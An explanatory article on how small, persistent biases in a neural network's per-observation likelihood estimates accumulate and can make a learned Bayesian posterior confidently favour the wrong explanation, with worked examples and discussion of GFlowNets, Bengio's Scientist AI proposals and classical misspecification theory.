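# How small per-observation likelihood errors add up in learned posteriors

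## From scoring one observation to a posterior over explanations

Bayesian inference weighs rival explanations for the same observations. It multiplies each explanation's prior, its probability before the observations, by its likelihood, the probability of the observations if the explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the observations. People traditionally wrote the likelihood as a formula, but in a learned posterior a neural network estimates it. A second network often learns to sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

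The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero want to build a general-purpose AI this way, partly because a system that keeps considering several explanations should make fewer confident mistakes. Whether it does depends a good deal on how accurate its likelihood estimates are. The network estimates a likelihood for every observation, and Bayes' rule multiplies these estimates together, so small errors can add up.

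### Two explanations, three observations

Suppose a town's tap water sometimes runs cloudy and an engineer is considering two explanations. Under A, a cracked pipe is letting soil in, and any sample of the water has a 0.6 chance of being cloudy. Under B, an old filter is shedding particles, and the chance is 0.3. A is correct, but the engineer gives it a prior of 1/3 and B a prior of 2/3 because B is simpler. She then draws three samples. The first two are cloudy and the third is clear.

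| | Under A | Under B | Log of the ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.69 |
| First sample, cloudy | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 |
| Second sample, cloudy | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 |
| Third sample, clear | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.56 |
| Product (for the logs, sum) | 0.048 | 0.042 | +0.13 |

The two products sum to 0.090, so the posterior probability of A is 0.048/0.090, or 53%, up from one in three before the three samples.

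Multiplying the rows is valid only if the samples are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true explanation, one sample provides no information about the others. If the engineer filled all three bottles from the same bucket, a cloudy first bottle would make a cloudy second one almost certain, and multiplying would count one piece of evidence three times. Bayes' rule still works in that case, but each factor must be the probability of a sample given the explanation and all earlier samples.

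The last column of the table holds the same calculation in logarithms. The odds of A over B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid A)}{p(x_i\mid B)}$$

Log odds in natural logarithms are measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, three nats mean about 95%, and seven mean about 99.9%, so even a small total can mean near certainty.

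Each new sample moves the running total up or down. If A is right, 60% of samples are cloudy and contribute +0.69, while the other 40% contribute −0.56, which averages out to 0.19 nats per sample in favour of A. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

$$D=\sum_x p(x\mid A)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}$$

The KL divergence, D, measures how much log-probability a forecaster loses per observation by predicting with B when A generates the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when A and B make identical predictions. So with exact likelihoods, the evidence favors the right explanation on average, even if single samples favor the wrong one. Below, D is called the "true gap" between A and B. It is small here, but over a hundred samples it would add up to about 19 nats, or odds of more than 200 million to one before accounting for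 the prior.

Physicists and many machine-learning researchers write the same posterior in terms of energy. The energy of an explanation h is its negative log prior plus its summed negative log-likelihoods, and its weight falls exponentially as its energy rises:

$$E(h)=-\log P(h)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid h),\qquad \text{weight}(h)\propto e^{-\beta E(h)}$$

A has an energy of 3.04 and B has an energy of 3.17. The difference of 0.13 nats is in the bottom row of the table. The exponent β equals 1 in Bayes' rule, and larger values put more weight on the explanation with the lowest energy.

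### When a network supplies the likelihood

The engineer knew the chance of a cloudy sample under each explanation. For most useful questions, nobody knows these probabilities, so a trained network has to estimate them. We call this network the scorer and write its estimate as q(x|h) to distinguish it from the true likelihood p(x|h). The per-observation error is log q(x|h) minus log p(x|h), in nats.

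Suppose the scorer is exact about the cracked pipe but slightly overestimates the chance of a cloudy sample under the old filter, giving 0.35 when the truth is 0.30. B's likelihood for the three samples rises from 0.063 to 0.080, its weight (likelihood times prior) rises from 0.042 to 0.053, and the posterior probability of A drops from 53% to 47%. In logarithms, the error adds 0.15 nats to B for each cloudy sample and subtracts 0.07 for the clear one. The total, 0.23 nats, is larger than A's original lead. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't correct the error, because it scales A and B by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

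### Training a sampler

An engineer can work through two explanations by hand. But if each explanation consists of twenty statements, each chosen from a hundred options, there are 10⁴⁰ possible explanations, and no computer can add up all their weights to convert them into probabilities. One alternative is to train a sampler, a network that produces explanations one at a time, each with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

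Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, are samplers of this kind. They draw discrete objects with probability proportional to a non-negative reward (*Boosted GFlowNets*, 2025). The network starts from an empty state and adds one piece at a time, choosing each at random with learned probabilities, until it picks a special exit action or the object is complete (tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain, 2022). The finished object then receives its reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, or exp(−E) in the energy notation, a fully trained GFlowNet samples from the Bayesian posterior. A search for the highest reward would return the cracked pipe every time, whereas a GFlowNet should return it in 53% of draws and the old filter in the other 47%.

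Developers can train such a network in several ways. A common one is the trajectory balance loss, which Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) restates in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\left(\log\prod_{t}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})-\log\left[\frac{R(x)}{Z}\prod_{t}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)\right]\right)^2$$

Here τ is one sequence of states s from the empty start to a finished explanation x. P_F is the probability the sampler gives each forward step, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a single learned estimate of the total reward of all explanations. P_B is the probability of each backward step. It matters when the same object can be assembled in several orders, because the reward must then be divided among those routes. A language model writes from left to right, so each text has only one route, and P_B is always 1 and can be omitted.

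The sampler chooses between the two explanations of the cloudy water in a single step. Suppose it currently picks A and B equally often and Z is already 0.090. When it draws A, the loss compares 0.5 with 0.048/0.090, or 0.533, and the update raises the probability of A. When it draws B, the loss compares 0.5 with 0.467, and the update lowers the probability of B. The loss is zero for both only when the sampler picks A 53% of the time and Z equals 0.090. Training therefore finds the total without summing the rewards, which makes the method attractive when there are 10⁴⁰ of them.

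All of this training uses only the reward. Bengio, Malkin and Jain see this as an advantage because there is no fixed dataset to overfit, and the sampler's quality depends on how much computing power is available for querying the reward. The main danger, in their view, is that the network underfits the reward. When a learned scorer supplies the likelihood inside the reward, a tighter fit brings the sampler closer to the scorer's posterior, even if that posterior is wrong. Trained perfectly on the flawed scorer above, the sampler would produce the cracked pipe in 47% of draws, and more training on the same reward would not recover the missing six percentage points.

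*GFlowPO* (2026), a method that searches for good prompts for language models, shows that the choice of reward can matter in practice. The textbook reward would have been the likelihood of the training data under a prompt times a prior from a reference model. For most of the paper's tasks, this likelihood correlated only weakly with accuracy on test questions, and *GFlowPO* replaced it with a count of correct training answers. Finding the problem required the test questions, because even a sampler trained perfectly on the original reward would not have exposed it.

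### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio puts a posterior at the centre of an AI system because overconfidence in one explanation can cause harm. If the cloudy water is dangerous when the pipe has cracked and only unpleasant when the filter is old, a system that picks the likelier explanation will classify the water as dangerous. With slightly different samples, it would have classified the water as safe, and in both cases it would be far more confident than the evidence supports. A system that averages over the posterior gives a 53% chance of danger.

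*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post Bengio wrote after December 2023, proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior over hypotheses given all available data. The prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit it takes to write the hypothesis down. (The engineer's prior follows the same rule if the cracked pipe takes one bit more to describe than the old filter.) The proposed safety rule rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action will cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the rule will catch every major harm that hypothesis predicts.

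He sorts the network's possible errors into missing hypotheses, spurious hypotheses, and slightly inaccurate probabilities for the correct ones. Missing hypotheses worry him most because the network almost never samples hypotheses to which it assigns low probability, so its samples don't reveal what is missing. He proposes looking for them by drawing hypotheses from a more exploratory generator and from the scientific literature. He thinks more tuning can fix slightly inaccurate probabilities.

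That seems right for a network that approximates a fixed posterior with small errors. An error in the likelihood is harder to dismiss because it shifts the posterior that the network is meant to approximate, and a large enough shift leaves the correct hypothesis effectively missing. Bengio makes one related assumption, that the data are "genuine and not consistently erroneous", because the posterior could otherwise point to completely wrong conclusions. A scorer that consistently misreads good data can have the same effect.

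Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues published the fuller proposal in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* They argue against building powerful AI agents, systems that pursue goals of their own, and propose an AI that only explains and predicts. Its world model generates causal theories of the data, weighted by prior times likelihood, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. They name GFlowNets as one way to approximate both steps. They also want the system to separate what people say from what is true, because an AI trained to imitate human writing learns the errors and lies in that writing.

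They argue that ordinary training encourages overconfidence because, when many explanations fit the data equally well, the usual objectives don't reward a network for spreading its belief over more than one, whereas training toward a posterior does. They add that more computing power "reliably improves accuracy", which they count as a crucial safety property. This is persuasive about how closely a network can approach its training target, but less so about the world when part of that target is itself a learned estimate. They are careful to call the answer to a query uniquely correct only "according to the world model". They also acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these inference methods only on narrow-domain theories short enough for a small network to generate.

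The next full technical account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), keeps the posterior as the target and reorganises what surrounds it. The central component is now a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next, so a false sentence can have a high probability if people are likely to write it.

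To keep the two apart, the designers would rewrite the training data before training the Predictor. They would enter measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of who said what. If a resident posts that the pipe has cracked, the dataset includes the fact that she posted it. Whether the pipe has cracked remains an unobserved (latent) variable, whose probability the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence.

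A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that could explain whatever is in question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over several sets of them to improve its answer. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The training objective can be any non-negative function that equals zero only at the exact posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state this as a requirement and leave the algorithm open, though they cite earlier work with GFlowNets as an early implementation.

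In the terms used above, the Explainer is roughly the sampler and the Predictor the scorer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The same warning applies whenever one network both scores explanations and samples them, because a mistake in its likelihoods will tend to show up in its proposals as well. Agreement between the scores and the proposals is therefore not an independent check on the scorer.

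They do address confident error. For a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the exact posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the exact posterior gives it more than 10%. They prove that the share of such queries approaches zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on nearly all the queries people will put to it, and they note that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. The assumption can fail, for example, if a scorer's errors favor the same explanation on every observation.

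## How a constant bias per observation makes the wrong explanation win

In the water example, a small error in scoring the old filter overturned the ranking after three samples, and one more cloudy bottle would have restored it. Over many observations, chance variation averages out, but a recurring bias accumulates. A 1% bias toward the wrong explanation multiplies that explanation's odds by 1.01 with each observation, and by about 21,000 over 1,000 observations.

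The right explanation also gains an average of D, the true gap, with each observation. If the bias is larger than D, the wrong explanation eventually wins.

### Where the errors enter

Write p_A(x) and q_A(x) for the true and estimated probabilities of observation x under explanation A, and e_A(x) = log q_A(x) − log p_A(x) for the per-observation error. The same notation applies to B. Replacing each true log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with the scorer's estimate gives the learned log odds:

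$$\log\frac{Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_A(x_i)}{p_B(x_i)}}_{\text{true evidence}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e_A(x_i)-e_B(x_i)\big]}_{\text{errors}}$$

The prior enters once, while the evidence and the errors each enter n times. Suppose A is right and the observations are independent draws from p_A. The true evidence then averages D nats per observation. The errors take away an average of b nats, where b is the differential bias, the average amount by which the scorer's errors favor B over A:

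$$b=\sum_x p_A(x)\,\big[e_B(x)-e_A(x)\big]$$

So the learned log odds change by an average of D − b per observation. The posterior moves toward A if this drift is positive and toward B if it is negative.

The drift has a second form that is easier to interpret. When the errors and the true evidence are added together, the true likelihoods cancel and only the scorer's estimates remain. Adding and subtracting log p_A(x) then turns the result into a difference between two KL divergences, where KL(p, q) is the loss from predicting with q when p generates the data:

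$$D-b=\sum_x p_A(x)\log\frac{q_A(x)}{q_B(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p_A,q_B)-\mathrm{KL}(p_A,q_A)$$

In the long run, B wins exactly when the scorer's version of B predicts the data better than the scorer's version of A. B's actual predictions do not appear in the formula. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the same difference for a person who considers two theories when a third is true. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) finds it in groups whose members adopt one another's ways of interpreting evidence, where the evidence also pushes belief "toward whichever hypothesis its model explains better".

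The formula also shows that errors about A and errors about B have different effects. Errors about A, the right explanation, average −KL(p_A, q_A), which is never positive. Any error in scoring A therefore lowers A's score on average, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Errors about B can help or hurt B, but they can't make it win in the long run if the scorer is exact about A, because KL(p_A, q_A) is then zero and the drift can't be negative. In the water example, the scorer was wrong only about the old filter. The error reduces the drift from 0.19 to 0.13 nats per sample, so the cracked pipe still wins but needs about 50% more samples to build up the same lead.

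This protection requires the scorer's probabilities to sum to one over all possible observations. If the scorer outputs raw scores without this constraint, its scores for B can be too high on every observation, and B can win even if the scores for A are exact.

### A coin that the scorer gets wrong

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.60. Explanation A is that the probability is 0.60, and explanation B is that the coin is fair, with probability 0.50. The scorer uses B's probability exactly but overstates A's as 0.72. A and B have equal priors.

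Over ten tosses with exactly six heads, an exact scorer multiplies the odds of A by 1.2 for each head (0.60/0.50) and by 0.8 for each tail (0.40/0.50), which raises the odds by 22% in total. The learned scorer multiplies them by 1.44 for each head and 0.56 for each tail, which lowers the odds by 12% because the extra penalty for the four tails outweighs the extra credit for the six heads.

Each head adds 0.365 nats to the log-odds of A over B, and each tail subtracts 0.580. The average drift is 0.6 × 0.365 − 0.4 × 0.580, or −0.013 nats per toss, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. The KL form gives the same result, because predicting with the scorer's version of B loses 0.0201 nats per toss and predicting with its version of A loses 0.0333, for a drift of −0.0131. The true gap D is 0.0201 and the differential bias b is 0.0333.

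The table compares the learned posterior with the posterior from an exact scorer as the tosses accumulate. The typical odds are the odds that correspond to the average log odds.

| Tosses | Mean log odds for A, learned | Typical odds, learned | Chance that B leads, learned | Typical odds, exact | Chance that B leads, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.13 | 1.1 to 1 for B | 0.62 | 1.2 to 1 for A | 0.37 |
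| 100 | −1.3 | 3.7 to 1 for B | 0.62 | 7.5 to 1 for A | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | −13.1 | 500,000 to 1 for B | 0.81 | 560 million to 1 for A | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | −131 | 10⁵⁷ to 1 for B | 0.998 | 10⁸⁷ to 1 for A | below 10⁻²⁰ |

The chances come from the binomial distribution of the number of heads. The normal approximation gives 0.61 for 100 tosses and 0.82 for 1,000.

The magnitude of the mean log odds grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. At 100 tosses, the mean is −1.3 nats and the standard deviation is 4.6, so which explanation leads is mostly a matter of chance. The mean's magnitude reaches the standard deviation at about 1,240 tosses, and after that the bias mostly determines which explanation leads.

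The posterior usually becomes confident before then. At 1,000 tosses, it gives more than 99% probability to B in 73% of datasets and to A in 12%.

B leads whenever fewer than 61.4% of the tosses are heads. The true rate is 60%, so over a long enough run, the share of heads will settle below 61.4% and B will lead. More data normally corrects a bad start, but here it makes A less likely to stay ahead by luck. A strong prior only delays this. If A started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor, B would catch up after about 530 tosses on average.

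If everything else stays the same, the drift is zero when the scorer's version of A gives heads a probability of about 0.695, because it then loses as much per toss as B does, 0.0201 nats. With enough tosses, A wins at 0.69 and B wins at 0.70. In the other direction, A keeps its advantage until the probability falls to 0.50, where the scorer no longer distinguishes the two explanations. The scorer can therefore be wrong about A by nearly ten percentage points in either direction and still pick the right winner in the long run. A slightly larger error makes B win, and the posterior approaches certainty whichever explanation wins.

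### Where posteriors settle when the model is wrong

The coin is one case of a much older result. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the assumed model doesn't describe the data, the posterior ends up, under certain conditions, confined to a set of candidates that he called the asymptotic carrier. The carrier depends on the model, on where the prior puts its probability, and on the actual distribution of the observations.

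For a finite list of candidates and independent observations from one distribution, the carrier contains the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, among those with a prior above zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* sketches why. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation approaches the drift. The log odds are roughly n times the drift, so they go to plus or minus infinity as n grows, unless the drift is zero.

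In the textbook's example, a signal takes one value two-thirds of the time, and a person believes the rate is either 4/5 or 1/2. The 4/5 belief loses about 0.049 nats per signal and the 1/2 belief loses about 0.057 (the book gives 0.021 and 0.025, using base-10 logarithms). The person therefore becomes certain of 4/5, although both beliefs are wrong.

Berk's result applies to a learned posterior when the candidates are the scorer's versions of the explanations. The mathematics is the same whether a statistician wrote down the wrong formula or a network learned the wrong probabilities. The true distribution p_A isn't among the candidates, even though explanation A is, because the scorer's version of A is a different distribution.

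Many real problems have infinitely many candidates, such as every possible value of a physical constant or every possible shape of a curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, cover these cases. They prove that the posterior probability of everything beyond any fixed distance from the best candidate, P*, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. The theorem has four main conditions:

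- The observations are independent draws from a single distribution, which need not be among the candidates.
- P* has a finite KL divergence from that distribution, so it never gives zero probability to something that happens. A related average must be finite for every other candidate.
- The prior gives some probability to the candidates that predict almost as well as P*, however narrowly one defines "almost".
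- The set of candidates isn't too complex. At each distance from P*, a limited number of groups must cover all the candidates, and the data must be able to tell each group apart from P*.

Kleijn and van der Vaart call it "no great surprise" that the posterior settles at the minimum-KL point, since the likelihood is highest there. The hard part was showing how fast it converges. Convergence is slower when the set of candidates is more complex or when the prior puts little probability near P*.

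The coin example easily meets the conditions because there are only two candidates, both have nonzero priors, and the scorer always gives heads and tails nonzero probability. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) makes a similar point about data with finitely many possible outcomes, where the prior only needs to include the relevant candidates. The requirement of nonzero probabilities does matter for neural scorers, because if the scorer gives an outcome zero probability under A and that outcome occurs, A's posterior falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it.

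If several candidates tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may keep moving among them forever, as one of Berk's examples shows. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct. Ties are uncommon in practice, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that the best candidate is unique for a large class of well-behaved distributions.

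These theorems show that a posterior under a wrong model still finds the best approximation available, which makes it useful for predicting more of the same data. In the coin example, the posterior settles on a heads probability of 0.50, which is a better forecast for a 0.60 coin than 0.72 would be. But the posterior can mislead someone who uses it to decide which explanation is true. An engineer who wants to know whether the pipe has cracked could get the wrong answer, because the explanation that fits best can still be wrong.

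A learned posterior is most likely to violate the condition that the data come from a single source. A general-purpose system receives measurements, documents and images, and its scorer may be accurate on some and biased on others. If the mix stays constant, the result still holds, with the drift averaged over the mix. If the mix changes, the drift changes too and can switch sign.

The analysis is more complicated when the system chooses what to observe. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) applies Berk's theorem to learners whose actions don't affect the data. When actions do affect the data, it gives each action its own set of best-fitting explanations. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies a learner that picks its actions according to its current beliefs. The drift is then an average of the drifts under the different actions, weighted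 by the beliefs. The beliefs either fluctuate indefinitely or drift until they rule out some of the models. A system that designs its own experiments could therefore move toward a wrong explanation partly because of the experiments it chose.

### How the size of the bias changes the outcome

The next table uses the same coin to show the effect of different levels of bias. In every row, the true heads probabilities are still 0.60 under A and 0.50 under B, so D is 0.020 nats per toss.

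| Scorer's heads probability under A and B | Bias b | Drift | Chance that B leads after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.50 | 0.033 | −0.013 | 0.81 |
| 0.69 and 0.50 | 0.018 | +0.002 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 (exact) | 0 | +0.020 | 0.0007 |
| 0.60 and 0.45 | −0.025 | +0.045 | about one in a million |

When b is larger than D, as in the top row, the posterior concentrates on B, and the probability of A shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses. At the typical odds for 1,000 tosses, a sampler trained to match this posterior would produce A about once in 500,000 draws, even though A's prior was one half.

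With a bias just below D, the right explanation still comes out ahead in the long run, but this can take a very large number of tosses. With a score of 0.69, the drift is a tenth of its correct size, and the noise in each toss is about twice as large as with an exact scorer. The number of tosses needed for the drift to stand out grows with the square of the ratio of noise to drift. With an exact scorer, the mean log odds are two standard deviations above zero after about 390 tosses, compared with about 148,000 for the scorer that gives 0.69.

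During that time, the posterior often concentrates on either A or B. After 1,000 tosses, it assigns A more than 99% probability in 41% of datasets and assigns B more than 99% in 29%. A user who sees only one dataset can't tell from the posterior whether the favored explanation is the right one.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied a similar case while investigating why Bayesian methods produce such high confidence in evolutionary trees. They compared two wrong models of a fair coin, one with a heads probability of 0.42 and the other with 0.60. The 0.42 model is less wrong and eventually wins, but with too little data the method can be overconfident in the 0.60 model. With 1,000 tosses, the 0.60 model receives a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 tosses to 11,611.

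The same calculation applies to a learned posterior where the coin is fair under A, but the scorer uses 0.42 for A and the correct 0.60 for B. The bias is then about two-thirds of the true gap D, so even a bias that isn't very close to D can cause years of trouble for someone who collects data slowly.

Yang and Zhu add that strong support for the worse model doesn't appear when both models are wrong in the same direction, such as 0.40 and 0.42 for a fair coin. The drift formula helps explain why. Comparing 0.42 with 0.40 gives the same drift as comparing it with 0.60, 0.0074 nats per toss, because 0.40 and 0.60 are equally far from 0.50. But models with 0.40 and 0.42 assign almost the same probability to each toss, so the standard deviation of the log odds is only 0.04 nats per toss, compared with 0.36 for 0.42 and 0.60. With so little noise, even a small drift reliably favors the better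 model. When the drift is small, strong support for the worse model is therefore most likely if individual observations change the odds a lot.

A negative b means that the errors favor the right explanation. In the bottom row of the table, the scorer exaggerates how far B is from the truth, so A gains 0.045 nats per toss instead of 0.020. After 100 tosses, the typical odds are 92 to 1 when they should be 7.5 to 1. An exact scorer would need about 225 tosses to justify the same confidence, so the effective number of observations is more than twice the actual number. A test that only checks which explanation ranks first would still rate this scorer highly.

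A designer also cannot rely on errors of this kind to help, because the sign of b depends on which explanation is true, and nobody knows that yet. If the coin were fair, the scorer in the bottom row would understate the right explanation's prediction, and B would gain 0.015 nats per toss instead of 0.020.

Overconfidence in the right answer also makes the reported range too narrow when the quantity being estimated is continuous. Suppose a scorer uses a standard deviation of 1 for an instrument's errors when it is really 2. The posterior for the measured quantity still centers on the right value, but the scorer gives each reading four times the weight it should, so 100 readings count as 400. A range that should contain the true value 95% of the time contains it only about 67% of the time.

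Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe the general result, which Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012. For large datasets, the posterior is approximately normal, and its variance depends on V, the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak. The variance of the estimate across repeated datasets also depends on Λ, which measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next:

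$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{n}V^{-1},\qquad \text{actual variance}\approx\frac{1}{n}V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}$$

Under a correct model, V equals Λ and the two variances agree. In the instrument example, V is 1 and Λ is 4. Wu and Martin warn that the real coverage can be arbitrarily far below the nominal level, even if the posterior converges to exactly the right value. More data narrows the posterior and the actual spread at the same rate, so the mismatch remains.

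### Why similar explanations are the most exposed

A scorer's accuracy matters only in comparison with D, and D can be very small. For a coin, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two heads probabilities. If p is the true probability and δ is the difference, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

As a rule of thumb, when the scorer is exact about B, B wins in the long run if the scorer's error about A is larger than the distance between A's true prediction and B's. In the coin example, the error is 12 percentage points and the distance is 10.

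Now suppose the scorer is much better and gives A a heads probability of 0.62 instead of 0.60. The error lowers A's log-likelihood by about 0.0008 nats per toss on average. This removes 4% of the evidence for A over a rival that predicts 0.50, so A still wins easily. But a rival that predicts 0.59 beats A, because A's true advantage over it is only 0.0002 nats per toss, a quarter of what the error removes. After 10,000 tosses, an exact scorer would typically favor A over this rival by 8 to 1. The scorer with the error typically favors the rival by about 580 to 1, and the rival leads in 85% of datasets.

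An error of 0.001 nats per observation changes a probability by only a tenth of a percent, but it is about five times the true gap between coins of 0.60 and 0.59. Even an exact scorer typically needs about 33,000 tosses to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 between those coins, and over that many tosses a constant bias of 0.001 nats would add up to 33 nats. The total bias is therefore largest in the comparisons that need the most observations.

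Explanations can also be similar because they rarely disagree. Suppose two accounts of the cloudy water make identical predictions for 99 samples out of 100, and the remaining sample provides 0.19 nats of evidence for the right one. Averaged over all samples, D is 0.0019. If a scorer favors the wrong account by 0.002 nats on every sample, that account will eventually win. The bias is tiny compared with the evidence from the one informative sample, but it adds up to 0.2 nats over 100 samples. A neural scorer can easily have such a bias, because it may assign slightly different probabilities to the same observation when two explanations word the same prediction differently.

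Pairs like these become more common as a system learns. Early observations eliminate the explanations that predict very different things, so the remaining ones tend to make similar predictions about most of what the system has already seen. They may still differ on something it hasn't seen, such as whether the water is safe to drink.

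## Which scorer errors accumulate and which cancel

In the coin example, the differential bias b came from a single wrong number, 0.72. A real scorer makes many errors on every observation, but most of them don't contribute to b. Whether an error distorts the posterior depends on whether it differs between explanations and whether it recurs. A scorer can therefore be off by several nats on every observation and still produce the right posterior, while errors of a hundredth of a nat can produce a wrong one.

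### How each part of the error grows

The scorer's error on observation x_i under explanation h has three parts:

$$e_h(x_i)=s(x_i)+c_h+\varepsilon_{h,i}$$

The shared part, s, is the same for every explanation. The persistent part, c, is specific to one explanation and recurs on every observation. The fresh part, ε, averages zero and is unrelated from one observation to the next. In the coin example, the error on A is +0.18 nats for heads and −0.36 for tails. With 60% heads, the average error is −0.033 nats per toss, which is the persistent part. The remainder, which depends on how each toss lands, is the fresh part.

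Only differences between explanations affect the log odds, so the shared part drops out of the sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e_A(x_i)-e_B(x_i)\big]=n\,(c_A-c_B)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\varepsilon_{A,i}-\varepsilon_{B,i}\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of one water sample is so blurred that the scorer gives it a probability a thousand times too low under both the cracked pipe and the old filter. Both explanations lose 6.9 nats, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Errors like this are common, because much of what makes an observation hard to predict, such as camera noise or an unusual word, has nothing to do with the explanations. A scorer's average log-probability on test data includes these errors, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the posterior.

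The errors on A and B must be nearly equal to cancel well, though. If each has a standard deviation of 1 nat and their correlation is 0.99, their difference still has a standard deviation of 0.14 nats.

Fresh errors accumulate more slowly than the evidence. If the fresh part of the difference has a standard deviation of σ per observation, its sum over n observations has a standard deviation of σ√n, while the evidence grows in proportion to n. For coins of 0.60 and 0.50, the exact log odds change with a standard deviation of about 0.20 nats per toss. If the scorer adds a fresh error with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, the engineer needs about 25% more tosses for the same reliability.

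The persistent part grows as fast as the evidence. For a given pair of explanations it is a fixed number, −b, but it varies from pair to pair. If τ is its standard deviation across pairs and it averages zero, the variance of the total error is

$$\mathrm{Var}=n\,\sigma^2+n^2\,\tau^2$$

The next table uses a fresh error of 0.10 nats and a persistent error ten times smaller, 0.01 nats.

| Observations | Fresh error (nats) | Persistent error (nats) | Total (nats) | Persistent share of the variance |
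|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 10.5 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 100.5 | 99% |

The persistent error becomes larger than the fresh error after σ²/τ² observations, which is 100 here. A developer who tests the scorer on single observations would hardly notice the persistent error, because it makes up 1% of the variance in the top row.

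More data doesn't correct this bias either. When the true gap D between two explanations is 0.02 nats (2τ) and errors are normally distributed, the bias makes the wrong explanation win in the long run for about 2.3% of pairs. When the gap is 0.005 nats, the share is 31%.

### One network, many observations

Errors can be shared across observations even when the observations are independent, so independent observations don't guarantee that the n² term vanishes. If a baker weighs a hundred loaves on a scale that reads two grams heavy, the weights of the loaves are independent, but every reading is two grams too high.

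Training fixes a scorer's weights, so its error under each explanation is a fixed function of the observation. Over many observations, the fluctuations in this error average out, but its mean remains. Retraining on other data would probably give a different mean, but the same trained network scores every observation.

In the table's example, the errors on any two observations have a correlation of τ²/(σ²+τ²), or about 1%. A correlation this small would be hard to distinguish from zero in a modest test set, but it is enough to make the persistent part of the total error as large as the fresh part after 100 observations.

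Research on merging black holes provides an unusually clear example of such a reused error. Astronomers want to infer the population that the mergers come from, such as how common each mass is. Detectors miss faint mergers, so astronomers divide the likelihood for each observed merger by the fraction of all mergers that the detectors would pick up. They estimate this fraction from simulated signals and use the same estimate for every merger in the catalogue. They also average over each merger's uncertain mass and distance, using separate random samples for each merger.

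Talbot and Golomb (2023) derive the same variance formula in *Growing Pains*. The separate samples produce the n term, and the reused fraction produces the n² term. They also measured how the two terms grew in a catalogue of 69 mergers. The exponents were 0.7 and 1.6 for a simple population model, and 1.0 and 1.9 for a more flexible one. In the simple model, the reused fraction was the larger source of error once the catalogue passed about ten mergers. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inference on the intrinsic event rate* (2026) uses the same two terms for gamma-ray bursts.

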